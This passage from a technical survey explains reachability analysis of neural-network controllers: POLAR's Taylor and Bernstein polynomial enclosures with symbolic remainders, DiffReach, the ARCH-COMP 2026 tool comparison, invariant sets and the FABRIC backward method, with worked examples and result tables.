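1. It multiplies the incoming Taylor models by the weights and adds the biases.
2. It computes an interval for the input of each neuron.
3. On this interval, it approximates the activation function by a Taylor polynomial and by a Bernstein polynomial, each with a remainder.
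4. It substitutes the neuron's input into both and keeps the result with the smaller remainder.

The last layer yields a Taylor model of the control input, again in x₀. If an activation function has a kink in the interval, only the Bernstein polynomial is available.

For a general activation function, POLAR uses ReachNN's second error bound in one dimension. It takes the largest difference between the function and the polynomial at m evenly spaced points, then adds L times the width of the interval divided by m. L is a Lipschitz constant of the activation function, not of the whole network, and m does not depend on the number of state variables.

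POLAR compares the two candidates after the substitution because the better approximation of an activation function can give the worse final result. Huang and colleagues show this with two enclosures of the sigmoid:

- 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with remainder [−0.0000793, 0.000192]
- 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³, with remainder [−0.000242, 0.000242]

The neuron's input is x = 0.1y − 0.1y² + [−0.1, 0.1], with y in [−1, 1]. After substitution at order 3, Huang and colleagues report a remainder of [−0.0466, 0.0477] for the first enclosure and [−0.0253, 0.0253] for the second, which is a little more than half as wide.

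The first of these figures appears to be wrong. Applying the paper's rules by hand gives about [−0.0255, 0.0257], so the second enclosure is less than 2% narrower. Its polynomial's smaller slope, 0.24855 instead of 0.25, narrows the result more than the better fit does, because the polynomial multiplies the input's error by roughly its slope, and that error, [−0.1, 0.1], is hundreds of times as wide as either remainder.

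### The enclosure of a ReLU

For a ReLU whose input ranges over [a, b] with a < 0 < b, POLAR can compute the error of the Bernstein polynomial p exactly, without sampling. It encloses the ReLU in

p(x) − p(0)/2 + [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2].

This is valid because ReLU is convex, meaning that between any two points, its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. A weighted average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the same weighted average of the points. The Bernstein weights average the sample points to exactly x, so p(x) is never below ReLU(x). The two are equal at a and b.

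The Bernstein polynomial of a convex function is also convex, so the slope of p never decreases. This slope is at least 0 at a and at most 1 at b, so it lies between 0 and 1 on the whole interval. ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so as x increases, the gap p(x) − ReLU(x) cannot shrink before zero or grow after it. The gap is therefore largest at x = 0, where it equals p(0). This means ReLU(x) lies between p(x) − p(0) and p(x), and shifting p down by half of p(0) centres the error at zero.

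The gap takes every value from 0 to p(0), so no narrower interval would work for this polynomial. On [−1, 1] at order 1, the interval is 0.5 wide. The general method with 100 sample points gives a width of 1.03, partly because it allows for errors in both directions.

If the interval does not contain zero in its interior, the ReLU is simply x or 0, and POLAR uses that with no remainder.

Raising the order reduces the error slowly. On [−1, 1], p(0) is 0.5 at order 1, 0.25 at order 2, about 0.19 at order 4 and about 0.10 at order 16. The order-2 polynomial on this interval is the same parabola that CORA can use. On [−1, 9], the order-2 Bernstein error band is 0.81 high. The parallelogram's band is 0.9 high there, and the band for CORA's parabola is about twice as high as the parallelogram's.

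### The one-dimensional example, step by step

At order 1, p(y) = (y + 1)/2 on [−1, 1] and p(0) = 0.5. The two hidden neurons of the example therefore have the enclosures

- ReLU(−x₀): −0.5x₀ + 0.25 + [−0.25, 0.25]
- ReLU(x₀): 0.5x₀ + 0.25 + [−0.25, 0.25]

Subtracting the second from the first gives the enclosure −x₀ + [−0.5, 0.5] for the controller. The next state is then 0.5x₀ + [−0.25, 0.25], which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. This matches the zonotope result that keeps the link to the state, because the order-1 Bernstein enclosure is exactly the parallelogram.

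Sherlock and ReachNN both find that the whole controller is close to −x, whereas the layer-by-layer method adds up two errors that cancel in the combined function. It avoids grids but misses this kind of cancellation between neurons.

At the second step, the state is x₁ = 0.5x₀ + r, where the old remainder r lies in [−0.25, 0.25]. The neurons' inputs now range over [−0.75, 0.75], and the same calculation encloses the controller in −x₁ + [−0.375, 0.375]. In terms of x₀, this is −0.5x₀ − r + [−0.375, 0.375].

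Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic forgets that r in the state and r in the control input are the same number. It replaces each by [−0.25, 0.25] and gets

0.5x₀ + [−0.25, 0.25] + 0.5·(−0.5x₀ + [−0.625, 0.625]) = 0.25x₀ + [−0.5625, 0.5625],

which lies in [−0.8125, 0.8125]. The set has grown, although the exact one has halved. If the tool instead keeps r as a symbol, r − 0.5r leaves 0.5r, and the next state is

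0.25x₀ + 0.5r + [−0.1875, 0.1875],

which lies in [−0.5625, 0.5625].

The difference grows quickly. At the third step, the bound is about 1.17 with independent remainders and about 0.42 with symbolic ones. A polynomial in x₀ only postpones the problem of range enclosure, because the remainder is itself a range with no record of where it came from. Even with ReachNN's much smaller error of 0.01 per step, independent remainders would reach about ±0.57 after ten steps and ±33 after twenty.

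Splitting the initial set at zero removes the error, as in the exact computation with polyhedra. No neuron is unstable on either half, so the controller's Taylor model is −x₀ with no remainder.

### Symbolic remainders inside the network

POLAR applies symbolic remainders to the layers of the network. Let W be a layer's weight matrix and Q the diagonal matrix of the linear coefficients in its activation polynomials. An incoming remainder I then contributes QWI to the layer's output, plus smaller effects through the nonlinear terms. As with the time steps of a flowpipe, POLAR stores the matrices and the intervals separately and combines them only at the end. After three layers, the contribution is

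Q₃W₃Q₂W₂Q₁W₁I.

POLAR treats the new errors from each layer in the same way, but it evaluates the nonlinear terms with ordinary interval arithmetic.

For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x + 5) and ReLU(x + 3), and an output neuron that subtracts the second from the first. For x in [−1, 1], both hidden neurons are active, so the output is always 2. If x has a remainder of [−0.25, 0.25], computing a separate interval for each neuron gives 2 + [−0.5, 0.5]. Tracking the remainder with matrices gives it a coefficient of 1 − 1 = 0, so the computed output is exactly 2.

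The extra work grows quadratically with the number of layers instead of linearly, but it remains small because most controllers in this field have two to five hidden layers.

This technique would not help in the one-dimensional example, because the remainders in the two neurons add up instead of cancelling. The tighter bound there came from recognising that the same r appears in both the state and the control input. POLAR's published network algorithm turns the symbolic remainder into an interval when it returns the control input, so by itself it gives the looser bound of 0.8125.

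### What each technique contributes

Huang and colleagues tested the 12-variable quadrotor with and without the two techniques. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons and sets three control inputs every 0.1 seconds. The quadrotor starts with each position and velocity coordinate within a given radius of zero, and with no tilt or rotation. It should reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 after 50 control steps.

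The table shows the width of the remainder for the altitude at the last step. "None" means the computation did not complete all 50 steps.

| Method | Radius 0.1, order 2 | Radius 0.1, order 3 | Radius 0.4, order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor polynomials only | none | 0.0018 | none |
| With Bernstein polynomials | 0.010 | 0.0017 | none |
| With symbolic remainders | 0.0023 | 0.00022 | none |
| With both | 0.0011 | 0.00022 | 0.037 |

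Symbolic remainders help more than Bernstein polynomials. At radius 0.1 and order 3, symbolic remainders reduced the width by a factor of eight, while Bernstein polynomials alone reduced it by about 6%. Bernstein polynomials alone bring a significant improvement only in the harder cases, although Huang and colleagues write that either technique does so alone. They let the order-2 computation finish when used alone, and halved its final width when added to symbolic remainders. At radius 0.4, only the combination succeeded.

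In that hardest run, POLAR chose the Bernstein polynomial for only 3.25% of the 9,600 neuron evaluations. On a narrow interval, Taylor and Bernstein polynomials fit a sigmoid about equally well, but the Taylor error bound, computed from the derivative, is tighter than the Bernstein bound, computed by sampling. Bernstein polynomials do better on wide intervals, and using them for a few such neurons can apparently be enough to keep the remainders from growing too large. Since all the hidden neurons are sigmoids, the test does not show how much the ReLU enclosure helps.

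The extra operations hardly affected the running time. At radius 0.1 and order 2, the full method took less time (289 seconds) than symbolic remainders alone (319 seconds) or Bernstein polynomials alone (325 seconds), because tighter sets are easier to propagate.

The size of the initial set matters more. With the full method at order 4, the computation took 270 seconds for an initial set of radius 0.05 and 1,271 seconds for one of radius 0.4. POLAR handled larger networks better. At radius 0.05, it proved that the quadrotor reaches its target for controllers with two to five hidden layers and 64 to 200 neurons per layer.

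### POLAR-Express

Wang and colleagues list two main changes in POLAR-Express, the ReLU enclosure and parallel computation. The POLAR paper also describes the ReLU enclosure and says that the tool already used it in the 2022 competition, so this change is not entirely new. Wang and colleagues compare the enclosure with POLAR's general method on a system with three state variables and a ReLU controller. With the same settings, the ReLU enclosure gave tighter flowpipes and reduced the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

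Neurons within a layer don't depend on each other, so they can be processed in parallel on several threads. For the quadrotor at radius 0.4, using twelve threads instead of one cut the time spent on the network from 809 to 317 seconds. The flowpipes for the plant took about 200 seconds either way, so the total fell only from 1,007 to 529 seconds. For some very small networks, starting the threads takes more time than it saves. A ReLU controller with 40 hidden neurons took 0.09 seconds with one thread and 0.54 seconds with twelve.

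Using more threads does not reduce the number of terms in the polynomials. A polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables can have 1,820 terms, and each neuron in a layer has its own polynomial. Wang and colleagues name the number of state variables, the length of the control step and the number of steps as the main obstacles to solving larger problems.

### Taylor models of fixed size

One way to handle more variables is to give up most of the polynomial. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, present DiffReach, a tool that restricts every Taylor model to

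c + Az + I or c + Az + Bτz + I.

The vector z contains the n state variables and the time τ, c is a vector, A and B are matrices, and I is the remainder. The term Bτz captures some of the curvature over time, and the remainder absorbs the rest. For 72 state variables, A has 5,256 entries, while a full polynomial of degree 4 in the 73 variables in z can have more than 1.3 million terms for each state variable. Because all arrays have a fixed size, a graphics processor can handle many initial sets at once.

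DiffReach encloses the neural network using the backward bounds of CROWN, the method behind alpha-beta-CROWN, and requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. Two parallel linear bounds form a linear Taylor model, so the plant solver can use them directly. DiffReach treats the remainder of the incoming Taylor model as an extra input to the network and turns its effect into an interval at the output.

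Shen and Chou argue that earlier combinations of Taylor models and network bounds typically passed only intervals between the two parts, and they cite POLAR among them. The criticism fits the combination of alpha-beta-CROWN and Flow\* that Wang and colleagues tested, but not POLAR, whose network output is a Taylor model in x₀. POLAR also keeps higher-degree terms, while CROWN's backward pass accounts for how later layers use each neuron. Shen and Chou do not compare the two tools' running times or the sizes of their sets.

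Their largest test is a swarm of six quadrotors linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables. Computing 100 steps of 0.02 seconds took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. Shen and Chou describe no neural controller for this test, so it supports claims about large plants, but not necessarily about large closed loops. The tightness of the enclosure also depends on the system. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the enclosure of the hand's position was almost twice as wide as the simulated range in one direction. Even with the initial set split into 512 parts, it was 1.4 times as wide.

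Every operation in DiffReach is differentiable, so an optimiser can calculate how small changes to the bounds' free parameters, the planned actions or the network's weights would affect the size of the enclosure. In one test, 20 optimisation steps reduced the volume of the computed sets from 92 to 18 without splitting, and increased the running time from 0.002 to 0.11 seconds.

Long horizons remain difficult. For a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the volume of the computed sets was about 1.9 times the simulated volume at the standard horizon and 18.6 times at a horizon five times as long. These ratios exclude runs in which the enclosure became infinite, which made up 42% of runs at the longer horizons. Splitting the initial set into eight parts along the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

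## The tools compared on the same systems

The newest comparison of these tools is ARCH-COMP 2026, whose results Sasaki and colleagues published in July. CORA, JuliaReach, immrax and CROWN-Reach took part in the category for neural-network controllers. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Flow\*'s Taylor models of the plant, and splits the initial set if the result is too loose.

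### How the competition works

ARCH-COMP is called a friendly competition because it does not rank the tools. The participants agree on the benchmarks in an online forum, and Sasaki and colleagues warn that the compromises this requires may favour some tools. Each team submits its tool as a Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs to run. One server, with a 64-core AMD processor and 995 gigabytes of memory, runs all the images. Its published specification lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can use one.

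Each team also tunes its own tool for each benchmark. JuliaReach's developers, for example, set the plant solver's error tolerance anywhere from 10⁻⁹ to 0.5 and split one initial set into 240 boxes. The reported times cover only the final run, after the developers have found these settings. An engineer with a new system may need many attempts to get a similar result.

The twelve benchmarks each have at most twelve state variables. Some come with several controllers or initial sets, so there are 23 problems. The table shows how long each tool took to prove the required property for 13 of them. A dash means the team reported no result.

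| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | – | 66 s |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.04 s | 0.1 s |
| TORA, tanh | 4 | 2.4 s | 5.9 s | 0.04 s | 0.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | violated | 4.1 s |
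| Double pendulum | 4 | unknown | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | unclear | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | – | unknown |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | smaller set only |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | – | smaller set only |
| Cart-pole | 4 | smaller set only | unknown | – | – |

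For attitude control, immrax's results table reports a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

Two problems outside the table have known violations: a second double-pendulum controller and an airplane model with twelve state variables. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found both violations, in 0.4 to 6.8 seconds. Finding a violation is much easier than proving there are none, because one bad trajectory is enough.

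The remaining eight problems concern VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot every second on how to avoid another aircraft. The pilot may choose among up to three accelerations, but the tools analyze only a fixed rule for choosing, so a safety proof does not cover pilots who behave differently. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but find a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

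Every problem except docking and the cart-pole now has a proof or a violation from at least one tool. The teams report partial success differently. CORA's table marks the cart-pole as verified, with an asterisk because the proof covers only 40% of the initial range in each variable. JuliaReach also proved two properties for smaller initial sets, but its table marks both as unknown. Counting check marks would therefore slightly overstate CORA's results.

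### Adaptive cruise control

This benchmark closely resembles the cruise control system that NNV's developers analysed, with the same distance rule, 100-neuron controller and five-second horizon. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. At the start, the required distance is about 52 metres and the cars are 79 to 100 metres apart.

All four tools prove this in about three seconds or less, so the benchmark no longer separates them. (NNV's developers found their version with friction unsafe, but its front car started more slowly.)

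The result from immrax applies to a controller that acts continuously. This doesn't change the answer for cruise control, but it does for the single pendulum, whose angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds onwards. The other three tools prove that the pendulum meets this requirement when its controller acts every 0.05 seconds. With continuous control, immrax's developers found a trajectory that enters this range too late. Both answers can be correct because the systems are different.

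### The quadrotor

The competition's quadrotor has the same description as the twelve-variable problem on which POLAR's developers tested their techniques, with an initial radius of 0.4 and 50 control steps. Results for this problem therefore go back to 2022.

| Year | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | POLAR | proved in 1,271 s |
| 2022 | Verisig 2.0 | 3 steps in over 5 hours |
| 2022 | NNV | out of memory during step 1 |
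| 2023 | POLAR-Express | proved in 529 s |
| 2023 | Verisig 2.0 | failed during step 1 after 17,939 s |
| 2023 | alpha-beta-CROWN with Flow\* | failed after 3 steps |
| 2023 | NNV | failed after 1 step |
| 2023 | JuliaReach | enclosure exploded after 25 steps |
| 2023 | CORA | enclosure missed simulated trajectories |
| 2023 | RINO | division by zero |
| 2026 | CORA | proved in 33 s |
| 2026 | CROWN-Reach | proved in 3,466 s |
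| 2026 | JuliaReach | proved for a smaller set only |

Huang and colleagues ran the 2022 tests, and Wang and colleagues ran the 2023 tests. Both groups used a computer with a six-core 2.2 GHz Intel i7 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The competition's server has about 60 times as much memory, so NNV might get further there. The two results for Verisig 2.0 are hard to reconcile because it completed three steps in one test and none in the other after a similar time.

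CORA's 2023 result is more worrying, because an enclosure that misses simulated trajectories is not an overapproximation. Wang and colleagues also found that CORA's sets and simulations deviated from those of the other tools on a smaller system. Sasaki and colleagues do not mention these findings, so it is unclear whether the fault was in CORA and, if so, whether its developers have fixed it. CROWN-Reach has since independently proved the same property for the quadrotor.

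CROWN-Reach took almost an hour because it had to split the initial set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach's proof covers a set with one hundredth of the required width in each of the six varying coordinates, and therefore one trillionth of the required volume.

### Spacecraft docking

The docking benchmark is the harder of the two versions described at the start. It has only four state variables, but no tool has proved that the spacecraft stays below its position-dependent speed limit for 40 seconds.

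Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the competition, but the tools' results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. CORA's enclosure of the motion explodes over time even though simulations look stable, which would be a problem with any requirement. JuliaReach proves that the same nonlinear speed limit holds if the initial velocities range over [−0.14, 0.14] instead of [−0.28, 0.28].

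Halving the velocities also makes the property much easier to prove. In the worst corner of the full initial set, the spacecraft is only 0.007 metres per second below the limit. Halving the velocity on each axis increases this gap to about 0.205 and reduces the maximum initial speed to 0.198, which is below the limit at any position. The wide initial set and its narrow margin therefore probably cause much of the difficulty.

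Wang and colleagues tested the easier version, which has a smaller network and a smaller initial set than the competition's but runs for 120 control steps instead of 40. CORA verified it in 34 seconds, JuliaReach in 37 and POLAR-Express in 46. Verisig 2.0, NNV and the combination of alpha-beta-CROWN with Flow\* could not verify it. Because the network and the initial set are both smaller, these tests do not show which difference matters more.

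The cart-pole, the other unsolved benchmark, requires many more control steps. A cart balancing a pole must keep its own position, the pole's angle and the angular velocity within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tool must pass its sets through the network 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this frequent interaction makes the enclosures too loose.

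### Changes since 2025

The previous edition (*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had five tools and the same twelve benchmarks. The four tools that returned in 2026 ran on the same hardware and solved essentially the same problems as before.

The main change was that JuliaReach became faster. Its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on TORA with the ReLU controller, and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum. Part of this speedup may only reverse an earlier slowdown, because Julia compiler updates had made the old code considerably slower before the developers reworked it.

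JuliaReach's developers say that in 2021 it became the first tool to analyse every problem in a single year's competition. It cannot solve all of the 2026 problems, so the benchmarks have presumably become harder.

NNV, Verisig, ReachNN and POLAR (in 2022) took part in earlier years, but none returned in 2026. The competition therefore does not show how POLAR-Express would compare with the current versions of CORA and CROWN-Reach.

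### Comparisons by POLAR's developers

In 2022, Huang and colleagues compared POLAR with Verisig 2.0, Sherlock and ReachNN\* on a set of systems from earlier papers. They report that POLAR was on average 8 times as fast as the next best tool, and up to 71 times as fast. The largest speedup was on a TORA controller that mixes ReLU and tanh, which Sherlock and Verisig 2.0 do not support. POLAR took 20 seconds and ReachNN\* took 1,413, but ReachNN\* ran on a larger computer, which it needed for TORA.

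Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to six other tools, including RINO, which encloses trajectories in Taylor series with interval coefficients. Their main results table covers 29 combinations of a plant and a controller. The figures below give the number of combinations each tool settled by proving or disproving the property.

| Tool | Problems tried | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 29 | 29 |
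| CORA | 28 | 25 |
| JuliaReach | 28 | 18 |
| Verisig 2.0 | 17 | 13 |
| RINO | 17 | 12 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN with Flow\* | 29 | 2 |
| NNV | 29 | 0 |

Verisig 2.0 and RINO have results for fewer problems because they do not support ReLU. Three of CORA's 25 results are for the smaller system on which its sets differed from the other tools'.

In this comparison, POLAR's developers tuned all the tools, including their competitors'. They tried to find settings that gave enclosures of similar size, then compared running times. This method is reasonable, but it probably favours POLAR-Express, because its developers know it better than they know the other tools.

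A tool's settings can greatly affect its running time. On adaptive cruise control with a tanh controller, POLAR took 312 seconds in the 2022 paper, while POLAR-Express took 4.5 seconds with one thread in 2023. Wang and colleagues state that the single-threaded version is identical to POLAR for controllers without ReLU, and both papers describe the same kind of computer, so most of this 69-fold difference presumably comes from the settings. Verisig 2.0's time on cruise control fell only from 5,045 to 1,980 seconds. POLAR was 16 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 in 2022, and POLAR-Express with twelve threads was about 720 times as fast in 2023.

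Timing conventions also affect the reported times. JuliaReach normally reports the time of a second run, after a warm-up. Wang and colleagues measured the first run and got between 16 and 21 seconds for most of the small systems, however different they were. For TORA with a sigmoid controller, they report 19.5 seconds, while the 2026 competition reports 0.15. The competition's server is faster than their computer, but probably not 130 times as fast, so start-up time must account for much of the gap. The start-up delay occurs once per session, so it matters less the more analyses an engineer runs in that session.

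### Range enclosures and function enclosures

Wang and colleagues' results support the view that passing only an output range to the plant solver is too crude. When alpha-beta-CROWN passed Flow\* only an interval, the combination settled just two of 29 problems, even though alpha-beta-CROWN is an excellent network verifier.

CROWN-Reach builds on the same two components as the interval version but keeps track of how the control input depends on the state. On TORA with a sigmoid controller, the interval version gave no answer after 218 seconds in Wang and colleagues' test, while CROWN-Reach proved what appears to be the same property in 7 seconds. CROWN-Reach ran on a much faster computer and its own developers tuned it, but a faster computer alone would not have tightened the interval version's enclosure.

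Keeping the link also reduces the need for splitting. On TORA with the ReLU controller, JuliaReach, which loses the link at every control step, needs 240 boxes and 66 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needs 12 boxes and 3 seconds. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach's linear bounds no longer keep the number of boxes small. It needs 1,024, while POLAR, which uses polynomials of degree 4, handles the whole initial set without splitting.

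Range enclosures can be the better choice on easy problems. JuliaReach verifies the sigmoid and tanh versions of TORA in about 0.1 seconds each, compared with 6 to 7 seconds for CROWN-Reach. The initial set is at most 0.03 wide in each variable and the horizon is only ten control steps, so errors have little time to grow.

CORA does not fit this division well. Wang and colleagues class it as a range tool, yet it settled a larger share of their problems than Verisig 2.0, which encloses functions. In 2026, CORA was about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor. The important factor seems to be how much of the dependence between variables a tool preserves, whichever representation it uses.

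### What makes a system expensive

Huang and colleagues' quadrotor tests give the clearest evidence on the effect of the initial set's width, because they kept the plant, the network and the number of steps fixed.

| Radius of the initial set | Time at order 4 | Lowest order that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 270 s | 2 |
| 0.1 | 304 s | 2 |
| 0.2 | 396 s | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1,271 s | 4 |

The tests covered orders 2 to 4. Doubling the radius of the initial set adds little time at first, but the last doubling more than triples the time. Wider sets also need a higher order, which means longer polynomials. If the pattern continues, a somewhat larger initial set could be too hard to analyze without splitting it.

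The effect of the number of state variables is harder to isolate. Verisig 2.0 took at most 93 seconds on Wang and colleagues' systems with two to four variables. It took 1,980 seconds on the six-variable cruise control and failed on docking, attitude control and the quadrotor. With one thread, POLAR-Express took 11 seconds on the six-variable attitude control problem and 1,007 seconds on the twelve-variable quadrotor. Both controllers have three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. But the extra variables explain only part of the difference, because the quadrotor also runs for 50 steps instead of 30, and in the competition's versions of the two problems its initial set is 80 times as wide in each varying coordinate.

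As in the racing-car tests, the number of neurons by itself predicts little about how hard a system is to analyze. The navigation benchmark, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. The developers trained one with standard reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the other, while CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the first and 25 for the second. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, yet all three tools run on it finished in 11 seconds or less.

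These results don't show how the tools would handle large networks, because the competition's controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that network verifiers can analyse some larger networks in isolation, and they suggest using larger networks and richer plants in future editions.

### Reading an "unknown"

An "unknown" result "carries no information", as Xie and Alanwar put it. On the double pendulum, for example, CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds without an answer because of its method and settings, not because of a fault in the controller. CROWN-Reach proved the property by splitting the initial set into 225 boxes, and JuliaReach proved it by splitting the set into 72.

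The result also does not show that CORA cannot solve the double pendulum problem. On the standard navigation controller, CORA succeeded only by splitting the set repeatedly, which took almost seven minutes. Sasaki and colleagues do not report whether CORA's developers tried repeated splitting on the double pendulum, or how long they looked for better settings.

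## Safety beyond a fixed horizon: invariant sets, backward analysis and training for verification

The competition's proofs all end at a fixed horizon, but a driver may leave cruise control on for hours. A bounded flowpipe can still prove safety for all time if the system returns to states the tool has already covered.

### From one flowpipe to all time

Suppose the enclosure X̂ₘ after m control steps lies inside the initial set X₀, and no flowpipe up to then intersects the unsafe set. Every trajectory that starts in X₀ is then back in X₀ at time mδ. Because the plant's equation and the controller don't change with time, the same flowpipes contain the trajectory's next m steps, after which it is in X₀ again. By induction, no trajectory from X₀ ever reaches the unsafe set.

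In the one-dimensional example, one step is enough. On [−r, r], POLAR's enclosure of the controller at order 1 is −x + [−0.5r, 0.5r]. After a time s within the control step, the state lies in

(1 − s)x₀ + s·[−0.5r, 0.5r],

so its size is at most (1 − 0.5s)r. This never exceeds r, and at the end of the step it is 0.75r. With r = 1, the state therefore stays in [−1, 1] forever. The calculation holds for every r, so we can repeat it from the smaller interval, and the bound after k steps is 0.75ᵏ. The state converges to 0.

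An invariant set is a set that no trajectory leaves, such as [−1, 1] here. Checking for one early can help, because if the tool continues the same flowpipe with independent remainders, its bound exceeds 1 at the third step and containment in [−1, 1] is lost. A range enclosure fails the check immediately because it maps [−1, 1] to [−1.5, 1.5].

The containment has to occur at a control step, because between steps the plant still follows an old input. With a control step of 3, the state after time s is (1 − s)x₀. At s = 1 every trajectory is at 0, well inside the initial set, but at s = 3 the state is −2x₀.

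It is also enough if X̂ₘ lies inside some earlier enclosure X̂ⱼ, since the flowpipes from step j to step m then contain all later states. This helps with systems that leave their initial set for good, such as a spacecraft that docks. The check still fails for cruise control with the competition's state variables, because both cars' positions grow without limit. An engineer could replace the two positions with the distance between the cars, because the requirement depends on the positions only through that distance.

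None of this contradicts undecidability, because a safe system need not pass the check. For example, the counter-machine controller with the line JZ(1, 0) never reaches STOP, but its counter c₀ keeps growing, so no state recurs and the check fails at every step, even with exact sets. A person can still find an invariant set by hand, consisting of the states where pc is 0 or 1, c₁ is 0 and c₀ is any non-negative integer. But no algorithm can find a checkable invariant set for every safe system, because safety for all time is not even semi-decidable.

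Approximation errors can also prevent a proof that a set is invariant. The controller that turns the state x into 1 − 2|x| maps [−1, 1] exactly onto itself, so with even the slightest overapproximation, the computed enclosure no longer fits inside the interval. Starting from a larger interval does not help, because states beyond 1 or −1 move further away. For the proof to succeed, the controller has to move the state inwards by more than the enclosure's error.

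### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and computes the states that can lead to it. If none of them is an initial state, the system is safe up to the horizon.

For systems with noise, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish the states that may reach a target, under at least one disturbance, from those that must reach it, under every disturbance. Suppose the one-dimensional example has an unknown error e at each step, so the next state is 0.5x + e with |e| ≤ 0.1. For the target [−0.2, 0.2], the may-set is [−0.6, 0.6] and the must-set is [−0.2, 0.2].

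Forward analysis needs an overapproximation whether the property is to avoid a set or to reach one. Backward analysis does not:

| Aim | Backward set | Approximation | The proof succeeds if the computed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the unsafe set | may-set of the unsafe set | over | contains no initial state |
| Reach the goal | must-set of the goal | under | contains every initial state |
| Show a violation | may-set of the unsafe set | under | contains some initial state |

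In the first row, a missing state could be one that leads to a collision. In the other two, an extra state could make the tool wrongly report that a trajectory arrives.

If we know the control input, we can run a plant backwards by reversing the sign of its differential equation. But the control depends on the earlier state, which is what we are trying to find. We cannot recover that state by inverting the network, because a ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so many states can produce the same control. Different states can also lead to the same next state. Under the map 1 − 2|x|, the state 0 has two predecessors, 0.5 and −0.5, each of which has two of its own, so there are 2ᵏ possible states k steps back.

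Zhang and Xu avoid the inversion by using hybrid zonotopes that store each initial state together with the later state it leads to. The initial states whose later states lie in the target form the backward set. Akinwande and colleagues instead use optimisation to search for earlier states.

### FABRIC

FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis by splitting a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target. For safety, it checks that the forward enclosures avoid the unsafe set and that the last one also avoids the overapproximated may-sets for up to B steps. For a goal, it checks that the last forward enclosure lies inside the underapproximated must-set.

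To compute a may-set one step back, the tool finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which the next state can lie in the target. Each search is a mixed-integer linear program that encodes the ReLU network, the disturbance, and piecewise linear bounds on the plant's nonlinear functions. The resulting ranges form a box.

The first box is usually much too large, because the bounds on the plant must hold over the whole operating domain. The tool therefore takes the box as the new domain, computes tighter bounds there and repeats. We can reproduce this by hand using POLAR's enclosure of the controller in the one-dimensional example. On the domain [−r, r], the next state lies in 0.5x + [−0.25r, 0.25r], so x can reach the target [−0.1, 0.1] only if |x| ≤ 0.2 + 0.5r. If we start from r = 1 and use each bound as the next r, the bound falls to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and approaches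 0.4. The exact bound is 0.2, so refinement removes much of the error but not all.

To handle several steps, the tool can either enclose the set in a box after each step or put all the steps into one larger program. The larger program preserves the links between variables but takes longer to solve.

Must-sets need a different method, because the tool has to be sure of every state it includes. Akinwande and colleagues propose three ways to find a candidate box:

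- SHARP shrinks the may-box towards its centre.
- CRISP samples states, keeps those that provably reach the target, and fits a box inside their convex hull.
- CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains no failing sample.

The tool then computes a forward enclosure of the whole candidate box and accepts the box only if the enclosure lies inside the target. If no candidate passes, the tool returns the empty set, which is sound but uninformative.

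The tests use the competition's TORA, unicycle and attitude control benchmarks, but in discrete time and with newly trained controllers, so the running times cannot be compared with the competition's. The table gives times for the medium-sized controllers. The baseline, a forward method by some of the same researchers, uses the same kind of bounds on the plant.

| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety |
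|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

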